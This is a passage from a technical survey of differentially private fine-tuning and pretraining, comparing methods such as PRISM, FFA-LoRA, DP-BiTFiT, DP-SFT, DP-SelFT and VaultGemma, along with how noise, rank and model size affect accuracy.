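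That calculation greatly overstates the problem. Full fine-tuning adds noise of length ω√(d_out·d_in), and the noise-times-noise term is ω√r times that length. This gives their factor of three only if ω equals σ, but ω is far smaller in a real step. With their batch size of 200, C = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, ω is about 0.0005 and the ratio of the two lengths is 0.001. Even if the noise in both matrices accumulated freely for 10,000 steps, the ratio would only reach about 0.14.

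The terms N₁A and BN₂ matter more. *DEeR* (2024) tracked their lengths while fine-tuning a biomedical image model on endoscopy pictures split among 12 participants. Both grew throughout training, and faster when ε was smaller. This may be partly because accumulated noise makes A and B larger, which amplifies the noise in later steps.

### Why equivalent factorizations get different noise

Many pairs of matrices have the same product. Multiplying every entry of B by a number c and dividing every entry of A by c leaves BA unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. But Wang and Zhang (2026), in *PRISM*, point out that DP-SGD then treats it differently. The gradient for B becomes c times shorter and the gradient for A becomes c times longer, which changes how much clipping shortens each example's gradient. The squared length of the noise in the product, leaving out the small N₁N₂ term,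 becomes

$$\omega^2\left(\frac{d_{\text{out}}\lVert A\rVert^2}{c^2} + c^2\, d_{\text{in}}\lVert B\rVert^2\right)$$

which has no upper limit as c varies. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with A and B both of length 1, the noise has length 91ω at c = 1 and 640ω at c = 10.

Larger noise doesn't necessarily make training worse, because rescaling can enlarge the useful part of the update too. Suppose A is frozen and clipping shortens every gradient. Doubling A then doubles both the signal and the noise in the product, exactly as doubling the learning rate would, so the developer can undo this by halving the learning rate. The problem is harder to fix when the matrices in different layers drift to different scales, because no single learning rate suits them all.

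Wang and Zhang's method, PRISM, clips and adds noise to the change in the product instead of the changes in its two factors.

1. For each example, take the gradient G for the full weight matrix and keep only the part that small changes to B and A could produce. If Π_B and Π_A project onto the directions spanned by B's columns and A's rows, this part is G − (I − Π_B)G(I − Π_A). It is the same for every factorization of BA. RGP used the same kind of projection in 2021.
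2. Clip this part, measuring its length across all layers together.
3. Add noise that lies in the same restricted space. Its length is ω√(r(d_out + d_in − r)), which is 256ω for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, compared with 4,096ω for full fine-tuning.
4. Apply the noisy update to BA and replace the result with the nearest matrix of rank r.

The program does all of this with thin matrices, so it never builds the full gradient. PRISM also changes the Adam step so that dividing by a very small running average cannot magnify the noise.

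Wang and Zhang tested PRISM on Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, using eight language-understanding tasks and four sets of arithmetic and algebra problems. The table gives the average score out of 100. LoRA+ trains B with a higher learning rate than A. LoRA-RITE is an optimizer whose steps don't depend on the factorization, but it doesn't account for privacy noise. FFA-LoRA, Sun and colleagues' method, freezes A.

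| Method | No privacy | ε = 6 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with AdamW | 75.2 | 64.1 | 63.4 |
| LoRA+ | 76.9 | 67.4 | 66.5 |
| LoRA-RITE | 78.2 | 49.0 | 46.2 |
| FFA-LoRA | 71.2 | 58.9 | 56.9 |
| PRISM | 73.7 | 69.0 | 68.0 |

PRISM was the best private method on average and scored highest on eight of the twelve tasks at ε = 6. But LoRA+ closed about two-thirds of the gap between ordinary LoRA and PRISM just by using different learning rates for the two matrices, which fits the idea that much of the problem is one of scale. LoRA-RITE went from the highest score to the lowest, so making only the optimizer independent of the factorization is not enough.

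On the mathematics problems, PRISM also beat LoRA+ and ordinary LoRA on Gemma models with 9 billion and 12 billion parameters, scoring about two points higher than the better of those two methods. It needs almost no extra memory, but each step took 18.6 seconds instead of 9.4.

Raising the rank from 8 to 32 about doubles the length of PRISM's noise vector but made little difference to its average score at ε = 6, which was 68.4 at rank 8, 69.0 at rank 16 and 68.2 at rank 32. This suggests that the number of trained parameters did not limit accuracy in this range.

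### Training one factor or only the biases

FFA-LoRA keeps A fixed at its random starting values and trains only B. This halves the number of trained parameters and leaves N₁A as the only noise term. It also corrects an averaging error in federated learning. If the server averages two participants' B matrices and A matrices separately, the product of the averages is ¼(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which is not the average of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. When all participants share the same frozen A, averaging their B matrices and multiplying by A gives the correct average. Sun and colleagues reported that FFA-LoRA did consistently better than LoRA in their federated experiments.

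However, freezing A restricts every update to r random input directions. On average, these contain only r/d_in of a gradient's squared length, or 0.2% at rank 8 with 4,096 inputs. Ordinary LoRA starts with the same restriction, because the gradient for A is zero while B is zero, but once B changes, training can move A towards more useful directions.

Wang and Zhang's results suggest that this loss can outweigh the benefit. FFA-LoRA scored 4.0 points below ordinary LoRA when both were trained without privacy, and 5.2 points below when both were trained at ε = 6. So training half as many parameters didn't make the model more tolerant of noise.

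Later federated methods train both matrices, but one at a time, which removes the noise-times-noise term from each step. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) describes RoLoRA, which switches between A and B each communication round, and LA-LoRA, which switches each local training step. The paper's own method chooses which matrix to train in each layer, based on how training is going.

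Training only the biases reduces d even further. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then adds a vector of biases. In *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) froze all the weight matrices and trained only these vectors, which contain about 0.1% of a model's parameters. The noise vector is then about 32 times shorter than in full fine-tuning. With RoBERTa-large on MNLI, their method (DP-BiTFiT) was only slightly less accurate than private LoRA.

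DP-BiTFiT's main advantage is efficiency. To compute the gradient of a weight matrix, a program must store the layer's inputs, but the gradient of a bias is the sum over tokens of the gradient at the layer's output. Bu and colleagues report that DP-BiTFiT is 2 to 30 times faster than full private fine-tuning and uses 2 to 8 times less memory. For RoBERTa-large on QQP, one pass over the data took 43 minutes, compared with 119 minutes with ghost clipping. But the method requires a model with biases, and many recent language models, including Meta's Llama models, omit them from most or all layers.

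### Is LoRA private without added noise?

Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026) proved in *LoRA and Privacy* that LoRA doesn't protect privacy on its own, even though A starts with random values. LoRA did reveal much less than full fine-tuning in the membership attack by Ilić and colleagues.

They studied LoRA with a frozen A. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, one step changes the model by

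$$-\eta\, G A^{\top}A$$

The matrix AᵀA is random and unknown to the attacker. When G is a single row, this randomness can be enough for differential privacy, as long as the gradients with and without a record point in nearly the same direction. When G has several rows, the randomness gives no guarantee at any finite ε, even with δ close to 1.

Because AᵀA is symmetric, multiplying the update by Gᵀ gives a symmetric matrix, −ηGAᵀAGᵀ. An attacker who knows every other record can compute G with and without the record in question, then check which version makes the product symmetric. The wrong version generally doesn't. If G has only one row, the product is a single number, which is always symmetric, so the test can't distinguish the two versions. Ordinary LoRA's first step has the same form, so it isn't private either.

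Hu and colleagues also attacked LoRA in practice, with 2,000 trials on CIFAR-10 images. Their attacker knew every record except the target, and could choose a target that was easy to detect. They measured AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a model trained with the target record than to one trained without it. The AUC was above 0.99 at every rank from 16 to 512, for both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch. This is consistent with Ilić and colleagues' result, because Ilić's attacker was much weaker. LoRA can make ordinary attacks harder and still give no protection against the worst case.

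Once noise is added, however, a low rank can strengthen the guarantee. Suppose a program adds noise to the gradient and then multiplies the sum by AᵀA. The result lies in r random directions, which usually contain only a small part of the difference that one record makes. At rank 8 with 4,096 dimensions, they contain 0.2% of the squared difference on average. Hu and colleagues count the chance of a much larger share towards δ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, their formula lets the developer treat one record's influence as about an eighth of its full length, and so add much less noise. A standard privacy accountant does not include this effect and gives the same ε at every rank.

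It's not clear how much of this benefit carries over to a full training run. The theorem covers a single release with gradients that don't depend on A. If A stays the same throughout training, the gradients after the first step do depend on it. The usual form of private LoRA also multiplies the gradient by Aᵀ before adding noise, whereas the theorem assumes the noise is added first.

Hu and colleagues' own accuracy test was a small one, in which they trained the final layer of a pretrained image network on CIFAR-10. With their privacy accounting, the low-rank method beat DP-SGD when ε was small. At larger ε the noise mattered less, and DP-SGD did as well or slightly better because its updates were unrestricted.

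### Choosing directions from a training run

Projecting the gradient onto random directions discards most of it, so another approach looks for the directions that fine-tuning uses. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a two-stage method called DP-SFT.

1. Fine-tune all the weights for one pass over the data and save the model at regular intervals. Compute how far each saved model has moved from the start, and find the k main directions of these movements.
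2. Start the private training. Reduce each example's gradient to its k components along those directions, clip them, add noise to their sum and convert the result back into an update for all the weights.

With RoBERTa-base, k was 32 or 64. At k = 32, the noise vector is about 2,000 times shorter than in full fine-tuning. The privacy loss depends on how the developer carries out the first stage. The table gives accuracy in percent at ε = 4. IMDB is a set of film reviews longer than those in SST-2.

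| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no privacy | 95.1 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| DP-SFT, main results | 93.2 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 86.8 |
| DP-SFT, directions from another dataset | 90.1 | 90.9 | – | – |
| DP-SFT, directions found privately | 78.9 | 86.0 | 65.7 | 35.8 |
| Adapters | 89.1 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 75.7 |
| LoRA | 88.8 | 88.9 | 80.5 | 43.3 |
| Full private fine-tuning | 75.9 | 78.9 | 60.0 | 33.5 |

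The main results look almost as good as those from training without privacy, but they seem to rely on directions that Zheng and colleagues found from the same dataset without adding noise. If that dataset is private, the directions can reveal a record, and the whole procedure doesn't satisfy ε = 4.

When they ran the first stage privately, using ε = 3 to find the directions and ε = 1 for the training, accuracy fell below LoRA's on all four tasks. This is expected because the first stage is ordinary full private fine-tuning, which adds noise to every weight's update, so many of the main directions it finds are probably noise.

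Using directions from a public dataset avoids this problem. Directions from IMDB gave 90.1% on SST-2, and directions from SST-2 gave 90.9% on IMDB. These results are the most relevant to a developer, but they are only 1.1 and 2.0 points above the best private baseline. Both datasets consist of film reviews, so this test doesn't show how well directions transfer between less similar texts.

The baselines were probably too weak as well. All the methods used a batch size of 32, and the private baselines used a clipping threshold of 10. In earlier experiments, small batches had made private training perform badly. Li and colleagues had reached 83.3% on MNLI at ε = 8 by fully fine-tuning the same model, but here full fine-tuning did no better than guessing.

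### Choosing layers with synthetic text

*DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects whole layers to train instead of directions. It spends a small part of the privacy budget on a synthetic dataset, then uses that dataset to choose the layers.

1. Ask a commercial language model for many texts of the right general type, with prompts such as "write a movie review". This step doesn't use the private data.
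2. Let each private record vote for the synthetic text most similar to it. Add noise to the vote counts, keep the texts with the most votes and label them by a noisy majority vote. By default, this uses ε = 0.3.
3. For each candidate set of layers, train a temporary copy of the model on part of the synthetic data and measure its accuracy on the rest. During this training, disturb each update in the most harmful direction, by about as much as the privacy noise would.
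4. Train the best set of layers on the private records with the remaining budget.

The third step is post-processing, so the developer can test any number of layer sets without further privacy loss. Choosing the layers uses an ε of 0.3, which leaves 4.7 for the final training if the total is 5, but only 0.7 if the total is 1.

Sha and colleagues also give a bound on the loss after one noisy step. Its noise term is proportional to d, the number of parameters in the chosen layers. For a quadratic loss, the exact noise term is instead proportional to tr(H), the sum of the curvatures. The bound replaces every curvature with the largest possible one, so it can greatly overstate the benefit of training fewer parameters when most directions are flat.

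They tested the method with 1,024 training records, a batch size of 64 and 1,000 steps. By default, runs also included 300 steps without noise, and the privacy guarantee holds only if those steps don't use the private records. The table gives average accuracy on MNLI, QQP, SST-2 and SST-5, a five-class version of the film-review task. OPT-350M is a Meta model about the same size as RoBERTa-large.

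| Method | RoBERTa-large, ε = 1 | RoBERTa-large, ε = 5 | OPT-350M, ε = 1 | OPT-350M, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 73.0 | 74.8 | 59.9 | 65.0 |
| LoRA | 71.3 | 74.9 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Attention layers only | 73.5 | 74.8 | 58.4 | 63.3 |
| DP-SelFT | 74.5 | 76.1 | 60.3 | 67.3 |
| DP-SelFT with LoRA | 71.4 | 76.2 | 56.4 | 59.5 |

DP-SelFT improved on the best baseline by 0.4 to 2.4 points. A shorter noise vector probably explains only part of this gain. The method trained 15 layers in the main setting. If these are 15 of RoBERTa-large's 24 transformer layers, the noise vector across the layers is only about a fifth shorter than if all 24 were trained.

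The choice of layers had a larger effect. On MNLI with RoBERTa-large at ε = 1, DP-SelFT reached 77.0% accuracy. When Sha and colleagues selected layers using random noise instead of the worst-case disturbance, accuracy was 67.1%, nine points below full fine-tuning. If both selections contained 15 layers, their noise vectors had about the same length, and the ten-point difference came from the choice of layers. Accuracy also fell sharply when the method kept far fewer layers, because too little of the model could adapt.

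At a total ε of 5, allocating anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0 to the synthetic data used in the selection changed accuracy by about one point at most. The larger obstacle may be the quality of the synthetic texts, because a commercial model can easily write film reviews, but its clinical notes or bank emails may be less like real ones.

### Do fewer parameters do better?

The evidence doesn't show that training fewer parameters generally gives a better private model. In Sha and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning of OPT-350M beat LoRA by 3.7 points at ε = 1, 6.6 at ε = 5 and 7.3 at ε = 10. With RoBERTa-large, full fine-tuning was 1.7 points ahead at ε = 1, and LoRA was 0.9 points ahead at ε = 10. The RoBERTa-large results are the opposite of what we would expect if the length of the noise were decisive, because LoRA's advantage should then be greatest at small ε, where the noise is strongest.

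Their comparison of three RoBERTa models on MNLI at ε = 5 better supports the dimension argument. LoRA was 3.8 points behind full fine-tuning for DistilRoBERTa, level with it for RoBERTa-base and 2.1 points ahead for RoBERTa-large. Full fine-tuning adds more total noise to larger models, which could explain the trend. But larger models also have better pretrained features, so a low-rank change may be enough. The result for OPT-350M favours the second explanation, because its full noise vector is about as long as RoBERTa-large's.

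In one case, models did better with more trained parameters. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and to convert its final vectors into token probabilities, a design called weight tying. In *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 and its smaller version, DistilGPT2, separate matrices for the two conversions. This added 38.6 million trained parameters to each model and made the noise vector 14% longer for GPT-2 and 21% longer for DistilGPT2.

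Accuracy on SST-2 at ε = 3 nevertheless rose from 78.4% to 81.5% for GPT-2 and from 80.6% to 83.2% for DistilGPT2, averaged over five runs. El Mais and colleagues think that clipping distorts the combined gradient of a shared matrix, but they didn't test this separately. Without privacy, the tied and untied models had exactly the same average accuracy and spread between runs. If the comparison was sound, that rules out greater capacity as the explanation. But an exact match is surprising for two different training problems, so the non-private runs may not have separated the two designs properly.

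Weight tying also affects ghost clipping, which adds up the squared gradient lengths of separate layers. For a shared matrix, the true squared length is

$$\lVert g_{\text{in}} + g_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 = \lVert g_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert g_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 + 2\,\langle g_{\text{in}}, g_{\text{out}}\rangle$$

where the two gradients come from the matrix's two uses. A program that leaves out the last term can underestimate the length. The clipped gradient could then be up to √2 times longer than C, and the stated ε would no longer hold. El Mais and colleagues included the missing term for DistilGPT2, but training time rose from 110 minutes to 877. With separate matrices, ordinary ghost clipping was exact and cut memory use from 14.3 to 4.7 gigabytes.

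The clearest results in favour of training fewer parameters come from medical imaging rather than language. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 49.5 million parameters to detect five findings in chest X-rays. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and training only the final layer on two datasets, at ε of 1 and 6, from three starting points. LoRA beat full fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 settings. The average gain was 4.3 points of AUROC and the largest was 16.3. On this measure, guessing scores 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100.

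Training only the final layer beat full fine-tuning in 10 of the 12 settings, but its average gain was just 2.1 points. So the method with the fewest trained parameters was again not the best.

LoRA's advantage also depended on the network's starting weights. It averaged 10.0 points for a network pretrained on everyday photographs, 2.6 for one pretrained on chest X-rays and 0.3 for one with random weights. This may be because LoRA protects useful pretrained features from noise, and a random network has none. The X-ray network has less left to learn, so full fine-tuning harms it less. Even with full fine-tuning, it scored 1.2 to 14.8 points higher than the photograph network did with its best method.

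## Choosing model size under a privacy budget (2025–2026)

LoRA and similar methods change how many parameters a developer trains, but the developer must still choose a model size. The best size depends on whether private training starts from random weights or from a pretrained model. When it starts from random weights, a larger model uses computation that could otherwise be used for larger batches, which reduce the noise.

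### What a larger model costs

A standard estimate of the computation in a training run is

$$F \approx 6 \cdot d \cdot B \cdot S \cdot T$$

where F is the number of arithmetic operations, S is the number of tokens in each record, and d is the size of the whole model because training updates every weight. If F is fixed, doubling d means halving the batch size B or the number of steps T. A smaller batch raises the noise-batch ratio σC/B.

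In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the best compromise. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters from random weights to predict hidden words. They tested 18 noise-batch ratios, from 2⁻²³ to 2⁻⁶, and also trained without noise. Every run used DP-Adam, a clipping threshold of 1, a batch size of 1,024 and up to 128,000 steps.

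McKenna and colleagues did not set a target ε for any of these runs. They assumed that the loss depends on σ and B only through their ratio, because privacy noise is usually larger than the randomness from sampling a batch. Under that assumption, one run can represent every combination of ε, n and B that gives the same ratio. They turned the measurements into a loss surface in three stages.

1. Smooth the recorded losses, and adjust them so that the loss never rises with more steps or falls with more noise.
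2. Extend each curve beyond 128,000 steps by fitting the formula E + A/T^α, where E, A and α are constants.
3. Interpolate between the tested model sizes, step counts and noise-batch ratios on logarithmic scales.

To find the best configuration for a given F, n and ε, they listed the combinations of d, B and T that use exactly F operations. For each combination, they used a privacy accountant to find the smallest σ that satisfies ε, given B/n and T. They then divided σ by B to get the noise-batch ratio and used the surface to predict the loss.

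### A worked configuration

With 10 million records, ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the best configuration has 49 million parameters, 11,000 steps and a batch size of 220,000. Each record has 512 tokens, so the run takes nearly 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Each step uses 2.2% of the records, and each record takes part about 240 times. A standard approximation gives σ ≈ 3.3, so

$$\frac{\sigma C}{B} \approx \frac{3.3}{220{,}000} = 0.000015, \qquad \text{noise length} \approx 0.000015 \times \sqrt{49{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.1$$

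With C = 1, the signal could be up to ten times as long as the noise.

If the developer instead trains 490 million parameters with the same computation and number of steps, the batch size falls to 22,000. The σ calculated with the accountant also falls, to roughly 0.7, but the ratio of noise to batch size still doubles. Since √d triples, the noise vector becomes about seven times as long.

Using more computation on the original configuration hardly helps either. Doubling its batch size to 440,000 would double the computation but lower the noise-batch ratio by only about 2%, because σ would almost double too.

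### The best sizes

The table gives McKenna and colleagues' best configurations at ε = 4. The computation is the amount beyond which the loss hardly improves.

| Records | Parameters | Steps | Batch size | Operations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.6 million | 1,800 | 4,100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 6.65 |
| 1 million | 19 million | 6,500 | 23,000 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 |
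| 100 million | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 |
| 1 billion | 330 million | 110,000 | 880,000 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.23 |

For the same amount of computation, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. A common rule for non-private training is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations would train a model of about 1.8 billion parameters, 36 times the size of the private model. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that good configurations usually process 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, counting repeats.

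Beyond the amounts in the table, only more data or a larger ε lowers the loss much. With 10 million records, raising ε from 4 to 64 lowers the best loss from 2.81 to 1.66. Collecting ten times as many records at ε = 4 has the same effect and keeps the stronger privacy guarantee.

McKenna and colleagues also compared three fixed configurations with 10 million records and 10¹⁹ operations. The largest, with 335 million parameters and a batch size of 1,295, was close to what non-private scaling laws recommend, but it did very badly at most values of ε. The optimal configuration matched the best of these three with a fifth of the computation.

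The noise in larger models explains only part of this preference for small ones. In an additional analysis, McKenna and colleagues fitted a formula in which the loss due to noise grows as d^0.07 at a fixed noise-batch ratio. By that formula, multiplying the number of parameters by ten raises the loss due to noise by only about 17%, although the noise vector becomes 3.2 times as long. The smaller batch has a larger effect. But the formula is a rough fit to a few model sizes, and they did not use it for their main results.

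Their predictions also rest on two simplifications. First, the experiments made less than one pass over the data, whereas the worked configuration uses each record 240 times. The predictions fit a setting where each person contributes many different texts, and they may be too optimistic for a fixed set of documents. Second, the predictions assume that batch size affects loss only through the noise-batch ratio, which is only approximately true. At one noise-batch ratio, the smallest model reached a loss of 3.59 with a batch size of 128 and 4.06 with 8,192. McKenna and colleagues could not explain this, but the differences were small among batches of 512 or more.

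Many combinations of model size, batch size and steps come within 1% of the best loss, so a developer can often choose a smaller model that needs less compute to run. Batch size can still affect privacy, even when ε and δ are fixed. At an ε of 8 and a δ of 10⁻⁸, some batch sizes gave nearly the same predicted loss but quite different limits on how well membership inference could work. This is possible because an (ε, δ) pair is only one point on the trade-off curve between ε and δ, and two runs that share that point can differ at other points.

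### VaultGemma

Google used a refined version of these scaling laws to design VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. For the training data, Google cut the 13-trillion-token dataset of an earlier non-private model, Gemma 2 27B, into short sequences of 1,024 tokens, which left more computation for large batches (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*).

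Training took 100,000 steps with an average batch size of 517,989 and σ = 0.614. The signal-to-noise ratio could be as high as 27 by the earlier formula, B/(σ√d). The run processed about 53 trillion tokens, which is roughly four passes over the data and 53,000 tokens per parameter. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction, which is good evidence that the method works for a model of this size.

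VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with one sequence as the privacy unit. A long document can fill several sequences, and the sampling procedure could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the general rule for groups of records weakens the guarantee to ε ≤ 14. The guarantee also doesn't cover later fine-tuning, which is why Noor and colleagues included the model in their audit.

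Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorization by prompting it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples. It never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, while every non-private Gemma model they tested sometimes did.

The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy, in percent, with that of two non-private models. ARC-E contains easy science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, SIQA covers social situations, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

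| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | SIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | 51.8 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 71.3 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 51.1 | 47.9 | – | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private pretraining now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma is based on the older Gemma 2 design. The gap is largest on TriviaQA, which suggests that private pretraining is especially bad at teaching individual facts.

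### Why larger pretrained models can still be better to fine-tune

These results are consistent with the 2021 experiments in which larger pretrained models did better under private fine-tuning. In private pretraining, the model learns everything from noisy gradients, and each additional parameter adds to the total noise at every step. A pretrained model that is being fine-tuned has already learned most of what it needs without using the developer's privacy budget.

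Fine-tuning datasets are also small, so computation is less often the limit. One hundred passes over 10,000 records of 512 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 6% of the computation in the worked configuration, which trains only 49 million parameters. The developer can therefore use batches so large that the number of records and ε, rather than computation, limit the noise-batch ratio. With LoRA, the developer can also keep d small when the model is large.

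Pretraining privately on such a small dataset would not produce a useful model. Even with 100,000 records at ε = 4, the best predicted loss is 6.65, which is equivalent to picking each hidden token at random from about 770 equally likely options.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested what private fine-tuning adds to a pretrained model's knowledge. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on 20,355 Wikipedia articles that it had not seen in pretraining. The model then wrote articles from their titles alone. The table gives the percentage of generated claims that the real article supported, according to an automated checker.

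| Training | Science topics | AI topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.1 | 32.9 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 53.5 | 31.6 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 53.6 | 33.8 |
| No privacy | 56.1 | 37.7 |

Non-private fine-tuning raised these scores by only 4.0 and 4.8 points, and adding privacy lowered them by 2.5 to 6.1 points. Private fine-tuning therefore lost most of the gain, and at ε = 8 it added nothing on AI topics. On articles from the pretraining data, Ramesh and colleagues found no significant difference between private and non-private fine-tuning, so the noise did not erase facts learned in pretraining. A larger pretrained model can help because it has already learned more facts, but it may still not learn rare ones from the private records.

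### Recent comparisons by size

McKenna and colleagues left scaling laws for private fine-tuning to future work, so the evidence on model size comes from direct comparisons. In 2026 experiments on MNLI at ε = 5, Sha and colleagues combined their layer-selection method with LoRA and reached 55.9% accuracy with DistilRoBERTa, 71.2% with RoBERTa-base and 80.5% with RoBERTa-large. As in 2021, the larger models had better pretraining as well as more parameters.

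Models that connect images with text show a similar trend. *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026) compared several image encoders at ε = 10. Accuracy rose on every dataset from ViT-B32 to ViT-B16 to ViT-L14. Only the step from ViT-B16 to ViT-L14 is evidence about size, because ViT-B16 is as large as ViT-B32 but divides the image into smaller patches.

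Results for newer language models are less clear. In *SynBench*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) privately fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on specialist texts. They used each model to generate synthetic texts, trained classifiers on those texts and tested the classifiers on real data. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100, and its second column shows the score for always choosing the most common label.

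| Dataset (records) | Most common label | No privacy: 1B, 3B, 8B | ε = 4: 1B, 3B, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsyTAR, drug side effects (5,102) | 41.8 | 73.2, 74.3, 75.7 | 33.9, 40.4, 41.6 |
| N2C2'08, discharge summaries (620) | 53.2 | 58.2, 64.8, 74.8 | 67.8, 67.4, 69.0 |
| DMSAFN, financial news (3,876) | 41.1 | 76.4, 78.9, 78.8 | 42.2, 40.6, 22.1 |
| AsyLex, refugee cases (7,999) | 51.4 | 30.8, 47.1, 46.9 | 46.8, 38.3, 29.6 |

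Without privacy, larger models usually did better than smaller ones, but at ε = 4 the order varied by dataset. This is weak evidence against larger models. On three of the four datasets, no private model clearly beat always guessing the most common label, so there was little performance to compare. On the fourth, the 1-billion-parameter model did better with privacy than without it, which is hard to explain as an effect of the training. Each average also came from three random seeds that changed only the classifier, not the private fine-tuning.

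Using a larger model did not make up for having few records. With a few thousand specialist documents, private text generation still did not work reliably when model size increased from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

### The failure at 11 billion parameters

Su, Guo and colleagues reported a clear failure with a larger model in *Bigger Is Not Better Under Differential Privacy* (2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune two vision–language models, which take images and text as input, a PaliGemma model with 3 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion. They varied the noise to give ε of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and kept the data, number of passes, batch size, clipping threshold and all other settings fixed.

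The 3-billion-parameter model trained stably at every ε and came close to its non-private performance. The 11-billion-parameter model's loss stayed high and flat, even at ε = 1,000, and its outputs shared few words with the reference texts. Its score for similarity of meaning fell much less than its score for word overlap.

The length of the noise vector is an unlikely explanation. At the same rank, LoRA might train four times as many parameters in the larger model, which would double the length of the noise. But raising ε from 1 to 1,000 reduces σ by much more than a factor of two. For instance, with a sampling rate of 1% and 1,000 steps, σ falls from about 1.4 to about 0.1. The larger model at ε = 1,000 should have had far less noise than the smaller one at ε = 1, which trained well.

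Other models of this size have also trained successfully, so there is no general barrier at around 11 billion parameters. In Wang and Zhang's 2026 experiments, private LoRA worked on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and private zeroth-order training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model came within about a point of the non-private scores.

The fixed settings are a more likely cause. In *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained image models with about 5 million and 85 million parameters. Even after they tuned the learning rate separately for each setting, the best clipping threshold and batch size depended on ε and the pretrained model. A threshold that suited one model lowered the accuracy of the other.

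They also derived the threshold that brings the noisy clipped gradient closest to the true one on average. If all B gradients in a batch have the same direction and the same length ℓ, their formula becomes

$$C^* = \frac{\ell}{1 + \sigma^2 d / B^2}$$

With σ = 1 and B = 1,000, the best clipping threshold C is ℓ/5.2 for 4.2 million trained parameters and ℓ/17.8 for four times as many. When every gradient is clipped, C acts like a learning rate, so settings chosen for a smaller model can produce steps that are too large for a bigger one. But at σ = 0.1 the best threshold is close to ℓ for both sizes, so this effect can't explain the failure at ε = 1,000.

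The remaining possible causes don't depend on the noise. If the 11-billion-parameter model's gradients were much longer than the threshold, clipping would shorten them severely, and with plain SGD the same learning rate might barely move the weights at any ε. A software error is also possible, like the mixed-precision bug that ruined full fine-tuning in the 2021 RGP experiments. The cause could also be a difference other than size, since the two models come from different families and only the larger one had already been trained to follow instructions.

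Unsuitable settings can distort comparisons of model size in other studies too. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) fine-tuned five models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, using LoRA and the same learning rate. The batch size was 16 for three models and 8 for the other two, including the largest. With 4.2 million trained parameters and σ = 1, a batch of 8 makes the noise at least 256 times as long as the average clipped gradient, while a batch of 1,000 makes it about twice as long. Poor results under these conditions are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

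Larger models don't always gain more from better settings. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a program that learns to adjust clipping and noise during training. The program lowered one model's average perplexity by 30.5% at ε = 0.5. It lowered a larger model's by only 1.3% to 2.4% across the values of ε tested, because that model was already doing well.

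Su and colleagues suggest that private LoRA at this scale may need extra measures to stabilize training. A simpler first test would be to train the 11-billion-parameter model with clipping but no noise, at several learning rates. If the loss still stayed flat, noise could not be the cause. If it fell at some learning rate, repeating that run with noise would show whether the original settings caused the failure.

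## Fine-tuning on data about people (2024–2026)

Suppose a clinic wants a model that drafts notes in its own style. It has 50,000 notes from 8,000 patients and a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. The clinic is imaginary, and its starting settings are all assumptions:

- The guarantee covers everything in one patient's notes, at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶.
- Training uses LoRA at rank 8 on two matrices in each of 32 layers, so d is 4.2 million.
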